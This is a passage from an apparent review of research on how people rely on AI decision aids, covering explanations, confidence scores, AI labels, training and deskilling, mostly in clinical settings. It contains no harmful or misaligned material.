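The most favourable recent result for written explanations comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

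| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% for the first |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain from the chain of thought to radiologists becoming better at judging whether the AI was right. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Like the car buyers, they were more likely to follow correct advice when they saw the reasoning. The AI was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so that group received better advice.

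The chain of thought still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's output was correct. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison isn't conclusive either, because it excludes many cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and some of the gap between groups may reflect differences in their skill.

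The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered little. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% when it was faulty. They were right to follow it in both cases, but faulty reasoning should have put some of them off if they had been checking it carefully.

On quick tasks, reading an explanation can take longer than doing the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether short messages of praise to students were effective. They had help from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. Participants spent about six or seven seconds on each message when they saw only GPT-4's answer, and ten to thirteen when they also saw written reasons or highlighted words. Written reasons increased over-reliance and highlighting did not, but neither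 significantly changed accuracy. The verification argument predicts this lack of benefit, because judging a sentence of praise takes less effort than checking the reasons for a judgement.

The explanation people prefer may not make them more accurate. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with explanations laid out as tables, decision trees, flowcharts or highlighted text. They preferred the highlighted text and trusted it most, but the layout had no significant effect on their accuracy. Average accuracy was already above 95%, which left little room for any layout to improve it.

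### One recommendation or several options

Some designers offer options without recommending one, hoping users will keep thinking for themselves. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared this approach with recommending a single option. They asked 228 US critical care doctors to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the group, the software showed one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated all the possible treatments beforehand.

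| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

The difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, but no kind of advice was significantly better or worse than none. The experiment doesn't establish that a recommendation helps doctors, but it is evidence against the idea that offering options protects them from bad advice. For example, when the options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose the listed treatments only 4% of the time, compared with 16% without AI. The list of five diagnoses didn't make Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists more independent either, although that list was ranked.

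The software's advice was poor because the researchers had chosen complex cases. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than the treatments doctors gave, but its advantage shrank or disappeared in several kinds of complex case. An operator that knew only the overall result would have expected good advice in complex cases, where doctors most needed it.

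Doctors who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors without AI, and good recommendations did not clearly influence them more than poor ones. But they adjusted some of the poor ones. They might, for instance, choose the same drug with a little less fluid. When the recommendation was poor, doctors who made a small change chose an optimal treatment far more often than those who chose a very different treatment.

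Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that seeing a single recommended treatment prompted doctors to reconsider the patient, while seeing several options drew their attention away from the patient. The doctors' comments offer slight support for this. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. In the group shown options to avoid, 23 doctors said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

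People can adjust advice in this way only when there are alternatives close to the recommended one. A judge who sets bail can choose a somewhat lower amount than the software suggests, but a police officer cannot partly accept that two photographs show the same person.

### Which explanations suit which tasks

The best evidence is for explanations that point the decision-maker to something she can check quickly and that would settle the question. For the breathless patient, a link to a recent heart scan would probably help more than another paragraph about the shadow on her lung. A caseworker could benefit from a link to the payslip behind a flag, or to the sentence in a file that a summary relies on. These examples extrapolate from studies of mazes and factual questions, and they need testing in hospitals and welfare offices.

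In many decisions, the person cannot verify the AI's output, even with an explanation. A judge can confirm that a defendant has missed court before, but not that he will miss it again. The survey by Fok and Weld includes four results on reoffending or pretrial decisions where people saw which features had affected the AI's prediction. People and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone in any of them. There is little evidence that showing the important features behind a risk score helps people catch wrong outputs, though an operator may need to show them for other reasons, such as a legal right to an explanation.

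Heatmaps have a similarly weak record. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, they did not clearly protect people from the biased model, and the two image-classification results for heatmaps in Fok and Weld's survey were also negative. The evidence on showing people similar past cases is mixed. In one result from the same survey, people working with AI did better than either alone when they saw similar images, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Chu and colleagues, however, cite research in which past cases improved doctors' diagnoses.

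A written rationale may be worth showing where the AI is reliably better than the person and the main problem is that people reject good outputs. It is a poor safeguard against a failing system, because it tends to make people more likely to accept the system's outputs, including wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against an output might reduce this effect, but none of these experiments tested that. Mishra and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller for the related idea that explanations should give people evidence to weigh instead of justifying a conclusion.

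Practice may matter as much as the form of the explanation. Before the main task, the maze participants worked with the AI on practice mazes and learned after each one whether their answer was correct. The car buyers had no such feedback. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results when people also had feedback.

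## Does it help to show confidence, past accuracy or the label AI?

A decision-maker who has no time to examine the reasons for an output may still want to know how far to trust it. Her screen could show a confidence score for the case, the system's past accuracy, or just a label marking the output as AI-generated. A confidence score can help if it is accurate and varies from case to case. An overall accuracy figure is much less useful, and the effects of an AI label are hard to predict.

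### What a confidence score has to get right

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the outputs marked 80% confident should be right.

Suppose a system answers 100 cases, giving 60 of its answers a confidence score of 95% and the other 40 a score of 60%. If the scores are calibrated, it gets 57 of the 60 right and 24 of the 40, or 81 in all. A doctor who is right in 75% of such cases can accept the answers marked 95% and decide the rest herself. She then gets 57 + 30 = 87 right, more than she or the system would get alone.

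Suppose the system is overconfident and marks the 40 doubtful answers 85%. That is higher than her own accuracy, so she accepts everything and gets 81 right. The system's answers haven't changed, but she makes six fewer correct decisions than she did with the calibrated score. Even a calibrated score helps only if she is better than the system on the doubtful cases, and if she gets just 60% of those right, she gains nothing.

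People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI repeatedly and adapted to scores that were too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But people can learn this only if they find out which answers were right.

She also needs to know whether the score adds to what she has already seen. Suppose half of patients like hers have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray makes her 80% sure that this patient does (odds of 4 to 1). The AI also gives 80%. If it relied on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, but if it relied on the same shadow, she should stay at 80%. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their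 own information. The researchers say this mistake and automation neglect are why the radiologists did not benefit from the AI on average.

Showing the AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when people were told immediately whether each decision was correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI showed high certainty.

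That shift is small, but it matters if an operator uses decision-makers' confidence to choose which cases get a second look. A doctor whose confidence follows the AI's will feel most sure about the cases where the AI is confident but wrong, so a colleague will not review them.

### One accuracy figure for every case

A system that gives every output a confidence score of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the decision-maker choose which outputs to reject. An overall accuracy figure has the same weakness, and it also hides differences in accuracy between kinds of output.

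Suppose software for reading chest X-rays flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so half its flags are wrong. It clears 810 healthy people and 10 ill ones, so almost 99% of its all-clears are right. Its overall accuracy of 90% therefore overstates how reliable its flags are and understates how reliable its all-clears are.

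In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, one doctor said that a briefing on an X-ray tool's high sensitivity reassured her when the tool reported a scan as normal. In the example above, she would be right to feel reassured about a typical patient. But if her patient had symptoms so worrying that half of people with them were ill, one in ten normal results for such patients would be wrong.

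The accuracy figure may also come from cases unlike hers. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks for language models focus on final answers or exam-style questions, whereas real care involves uncertainty and changing information. An accuracy figure can also go out of date, as it did in the heart-sound experiment.

Showing people a valid figure for an AI's past accuracy may not persuade them to accept its good answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time improved only from 37.0% to 49.8% accuracy when they saw its answers. Accepting every answer would have given them about 76% if the AI performed as it had before. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes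 an experiment in which clinicians diagnosing strep throat trusted an AI slightly less than a familiar scoring rule (4.65 against 4.95), although the AI displayed its performance figures and its recommendations were always correct.

### A traffic light for doctors

A warning about a particular case could be more useful than a general accuracy figure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to find a way to limit the harm from wrong recommendations. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had tested whether such recommendations mislead doctors trained in AI.

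Researchers asked 72 AI-trained doctors to work through six written cases. For each case, the doctors could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who did not know which doctors had seen the lights scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

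ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration explains how the light works. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. If the benchmark accuracy were 85%, for example, the software would produce these lights:

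| Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The average can hide one model's low confidence, as with ratings of 100%, 100% and 60%. The comparison with benchmark accuracy also makes sense only if the ratings are calibrated. If the models routinely rated wrong recommendations at 90%, the light would rarely turn red.

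A worse problem arises if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them gives a high rating to one wrong recommendation in five. All three would give a high rating to only one wrong recommendation in 125 if their mistakes were independent, but to one in five if they always made the same mistakes. The light beside those wrong recommendations would be orange or green, and a doctor who had come to rely on red lights would have less reason to check them.

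The trial may understate this danger. GPT-5.1 helped to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and a model is likely to be confident in its own mistakes. But the researchers planted the errors in the trial, and these may have been easier for the rating models to detect than the errors ChatGPT makes in ordinary use.

The result also doesn't show which cue helped. The benchmark figure might have made doctors more sceptical of every recommendation, or the light might have directed their attention to the bad ones. Separating these effects would take four groups of doctors, with one shown neither cue, one the figure alone, one the light alone, and one both. UCSF has registered an experiment with a similar design, which varies a display of the AI's uncertainty independently of another cue and of whether the AI's advice is misleading.

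The 7.6-point difference also combines the flawed recommendations with the sound ones. Half the recommendations were wrong, so doctors could have done better simply by distrusting all of them, which would not help in a clinic where errors were rare.

### Wrong percentages in breast imaging

Showing a precise percentage can do harm if the percentage is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, as written reports without images. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. For each case, about half the residents saw an estimate that matched expert opinion, and the others saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or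 routine screening.

| Residents | Correct next step, estimate right | Correct next step, estimate wrong | Median trust in the estimate (1–5), right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 and 3 |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 and 1 |
| All | 84.0% | 67.3% | 4 and 2 |

The early-stage residents trusted the wrong estimates somewhat less than the right ones, but often followed them anyway. When the case described a cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, recognised most of the wrong estimates and ignored them.

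With ten people in each group, a few unusually good or bad residents could have changed these figures considerably. Everyone worked with an estimate, so the study can't show whether right estimates helped or how much of the gap came from wrong ones. The early-stage residents classified only 44% of the cancers correctly even when the estimate was right, so some of their difficulty had nothing to do with the AI. Still, the result suggests that the people who would benefit most from a reliable risk estimate are the least able to recognise a bad one.

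### The same advice, labelled AI or human

Labelling advice as AI needs no calculation and might make deciders more careful. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and had to give their own mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, so the suggestion was too harsh, and 2 for others, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a human colleague or to an AI.

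When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. Their marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report an increase of 22%, or 0.30 points (interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics.

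When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction to the effect for harsh suggestions, but the interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, was wide enough to include an effect as large as that one. A separate test did show that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient suggestions.

The teachers rated the AI less favourably than a human colleague in both situations, so admiration does not explain why they deferred to it. Goulas and colleagues nonetheless attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to beliefs about the AI's ability. This explanation does not fit easily with the lower ratings. The teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

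Other experiments have also found that people's opinions of advice are a poor guide to whether they follow it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians by contrast rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as human.

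In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and quality barely differed between the two conditions. An operator that surveys its staff about their trust in a system could therefore miss a large change in how they use it.

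The AI label can also reduce reliance. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic result for a possible urinary infection, described either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test of the same accuracy. The doctors apparently revised their beliefs 41% less when the result came from AI. This experiment compared AI with a test the doctors used all the time, whereas the Greek experiment compared it with a colleague's opinion, so the two results don't conflict. The content of the advice may matter as well. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people can be too reluctant to accept an AI's accusation, whereas the Greek teachers were too ready to accept an AI's harsh marks.

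### What to show by default

An operator should show a confidence score for each case only after checking the scores against results from its own cases. It could then present the score as a record, such as "120 of the last 200 answers with this score were right". If 120 of 200 answers were right, the true accuracy is probably between 53% and 67%. With a smaller sample, such as 12 right out of 20, it could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to guide a decision.

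Without such a check, leaving out the percentage would be safer. The screen may still convey confidence in other ways. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured wording from a language model can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but found no study that tested this directly.

Overall accuracy belongs in the system's documentation, along with the test date and separate figures for flags and all-clears. If an operator wants to show a figure on the case screen, it should be the one for the type of output displayed, flag or all-clear. A warning light is worth testing in ordinary work, preferably with ratings from models that did not write the advice.

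The screen should label AI output as such, because decision-makers need to know where advice came from, but the label alone is a weak safeguard. An explicit warning might do slightly more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of people who were not warned. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

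None of these experiments followed decision-makers for months, so they don't show whether people would keep noticing a light or a warning they saw all day. Checking calibration is harder in welfare work than in cancer screening, because an office that refuses a flagged claim may never learn whether the claim was valid.

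## What training do deciders need, and how well does it work?

A warning light or a confidence score helps only a person who knows what to do with it, and many operators hope that training will provide that knowledge. Training can take four forms. A radiologist might take a general course in AI literacy, which explains how AI systems work and why they make mistakes. She might learn the weaknesses of the one system she uses, such as a tendency to miss tumours in dense breast tissue. She might practise on old mammograms and find out after each one whether she and the software were right. Or she might regularly read mammograms without the software, so that she can still do so when it fails.

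Researchers have tested some kinds of training much more than others. The most promising results come from teaching people where a particular system fails and giving them practice with feedback, but the evidence is limited and comes mainly from studies of lay people.

### Doctors who had taken the course

The traffic-light experiment followed a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group was offered error-free recommendations, while the other was offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About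 70% of the doctors in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

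These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered performance by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. The drop was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice, since some never looked at it.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken such a course, but it doesn't show that the course was useless. Every participant had taken it, so we can't tell how untrained doctors would have coped with the same errors. They might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the test, and give both groups a mixture of sound and flawed advice.

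Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply to the trial that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. If so, a mistaken colleague would have done as much damage as ChatGPT. The trial didn't test this, because no group received the same errors from another source, and experiments that attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human have had mixed results. If the problem is wrong information in general, doctors need less teaching about language models and more practice in checking any advice against the patient's symptoms and test results.

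Trained doctors can also gain a lot from a model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a second trial in Pakistan, in which 58 AI-trained doctors worked through up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained doctors did not get its full benefit.

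It is unclear how much of the large gain came from the course, because this second Pakistani trial had no untrained group. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the 50 physicians in the earlier trial, who had no comparable training, but they did much better without the model than the doctors in Pakistan, so they had far less room to improve.

The first Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse for these doctors than no advice. The doctors who received flawed recommendations in that trial scored about 30 points higher than the doctors who worked without a model in the second trial, but this comparison is loose because the trials may have used different cases.

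### Teaching where one system fails

A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives people no reason to doubt one output more than another. Training is more useful if it helps them recognize which outputs to doubt. In an early version of this approach, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some people experience failures of an automated decision aid while learning to run a simulated industrial process. These people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate inadequate checking.

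In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find a system's weak spots and write lessons about them. In their main experiment, people judged whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. An AI gave its own answer, with a confidence score and a box around any light it found. The researchers prepared and taught the lessons in four steps.

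1. They asked 25 people to judge photographs first alone and then with the AI. This showed where the people were right, where the AI was right, and when people chose to use its answer.
2. An algorithm searched for groups of similar photographs in which people were relying on the AI too much or too little. For each group, it compared two simple rules, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore it", by calculating

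   gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

The algorithm selected ten groups with a large enough gain. A language model then described each group in words. The software looked for photographs outside the group that fitted the description and photographs inside it that did not, and the model revised its description. In one example, the model first described a group as highways at night, then added that the highways were uncongested after it was shown a busy city street from outside the group. Each learner judged a photograph from every group, with the AI's answer available, and found out whether she and the AI were right. She then saw the group's rule, how often people and the AI were right in that group, and more photographs from it. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

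The researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They also tested whether it helped to show the relevant rule beside a case during the main task.

| Arrangement | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
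| People with AI, after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | – |
| People with AI, after the full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Full lessons, and rules displayed during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, but rules displayed during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, the full lessons improved accuracy by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant gain over people who used the AI without lessons. People who had taken the lessons also used the AI's answer more often and spent about two seconds less on each photograph.

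Mozannar and colleagues think the rules may explain this success, because practice without them did not produce a significant gain. But the full lessons beat the simpler practice by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each group. Much of the benefit may have come from answering a few cases and finding out who was right.

The lessons did not help on the exam questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations had already made some errors apparent, for instance by stating that the question lacked necessary information. The AI was also much better than the people, so they had less to add. Showing the rules to people who had not taken the lessons may have done harm, though the evidence for this is weak.

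Everyone in the experiment also read a card about the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph. The AI was right on 90% of those with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with between one and four. These figures are hard to use, because a person who knew how many lights there were would not need the AI. A useful lesson describes weak spots by features that people can recognise before they know the answer, such as a highway at night. People often fail to identify such features for themselves. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe an AI's weak spots in their own words. Only half got them right, and that half performed significantly better.

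A welfare office could adapt this method by comparing its system's flags with the results of full investigations. It might find, for example, that flags for undeclared income are often wrong for seasonal workers. But it would need enough cases with reliable answers, and it would have to recheck the lessons whenever the supplier updated the system. Lessons about known weak spots also don't protect against faults nobody has found yet.

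### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

After a course ends, people can keep learning only if they find out how their cases turned out. Berger and colleagues linked feedback to better results only where people also saw explanations. In the three studies with detailed enough data, people gradually relied more on an AI that was better than they were, but only when the cases contained useful clues. Psychologists have long similarly distinguished settings where feedback is quick and accurate from those where it is late, noisy or missing.

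People may learn nothing from just seeing a system's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that they believed an AI had extracted from tables of company emissions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the other half, but this made no difference to how well they checked the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have held firm beliefs about AI from the start or judged each figure afresh. A simpler explanation is that nobody seems to have told them the correct answers, so they could not learn from errors they had missed. If that is right, trainers who show staff a system's failures also need to point them out.

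How well people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, even though the tutorial explained these rules and they appeared at the bottom of every screen. Someone who cannot apply the rules of a subject will miss such errors however much they know about AI, so a caseworker may need a refresher on benefit law more than training on algorithms.

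People who had said earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't mean that a course should make people more sceptical, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the result were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject figures. Sceptics may also have differed from other people in ways that a course could not change.

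Doctors can fail to learn even when they see the result of every decision. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was equally effective in both halves.

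| Experiment | Recovered with and without the drug | Patients treated, by AI label (high, low) | Rated effectiveness, by AI label (high, low) | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 doctors) | 70% and 20% | 89% and 56% | 69.5 and 51 | 50 |
| Second (118 doctors) | 70% and 70% | 78% and 37% | 67.6 and 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors treated more of the patients whom the AI had labelled sensitive, and afterwards rated the drug as more effective for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern in the general public.

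The doctors' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "sensitive" patients untreated, and so saw little of how such patients fared without the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for these patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have reported that percentage and forgotten to subtract the share who would have recovered anyway, though the researchers did not test this.

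Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it looks. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if the same share of each group recovered, a doctor could not rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points from so few patients. A doctor who trusted the labels at the start therefore had some reason to keep trusting them. This does not explain why doctors in the second experiment thought that the drug worked.

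This result is compatible with the one for traffic lights because those learners found out directly whether the AI was right, whereas the doctors found out only whether a patient had recovered and had to work out what that implied about the AI. An operator could work this out for its staff by pooling their cases and reporting, for instance, that 70% of treated patients had recovered under each label. These studies did not test such a report, but it would draw on far more cases than one doctor sees.

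### Losing the skill to judge alone

The human-first order and the hybrid confirmation tree both depend on people who can judge a case without help from AI. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, these safeguards will become less effective.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres used an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

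Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large, and these doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The study did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more were men. The result persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Sánchez points out that seasonal variation or other changes in the patients could still explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warns against concluding that AI alone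 was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall. It was 0.062 per examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, accept that doctors' behaviour changed but object to calling this a loss of skill. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. They also raise the possibility that using AI makes doctors worse without it, in which case earlier trials that compared the same doctors with and without AI may have exaggerated how much it helps.

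A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

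| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers took it away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once people stop using it altogether. That would not reassure an operator whose staff use a system every day and may suddenly have to work without it. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, so it would have missed a loss of skill that mainly affected those.

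The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Learning with AI from the start may have a different effect from adopting it after decades of practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI detection did better in their later examinations than those who learned without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

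Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees in another letter about the Polish study. They cite an experiment in which doctors looked at less of the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. None of these studies tested whether practice without AI preserves skill. The human-first order might also help preserve it, but that too needs testing.

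### What a course should contain

A general introduction to AI can be short. It may help an operator meet a legal duty on AI literacy, but there is little reason to expect it to protect people from a convincing wrong answer. Most of the training time should go to practice on the system's own past cases.

| Part of the course | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| General introduction to AI | Two trials of trained doctors, but neither had an untrained group for comparison |
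| Weak spots of the system in use | Tested on lay people, and helped on one task out of two |
| Practice cases, with the correct answer after each | Linked to better results when people also saw explanations, but rarely tested on its own |
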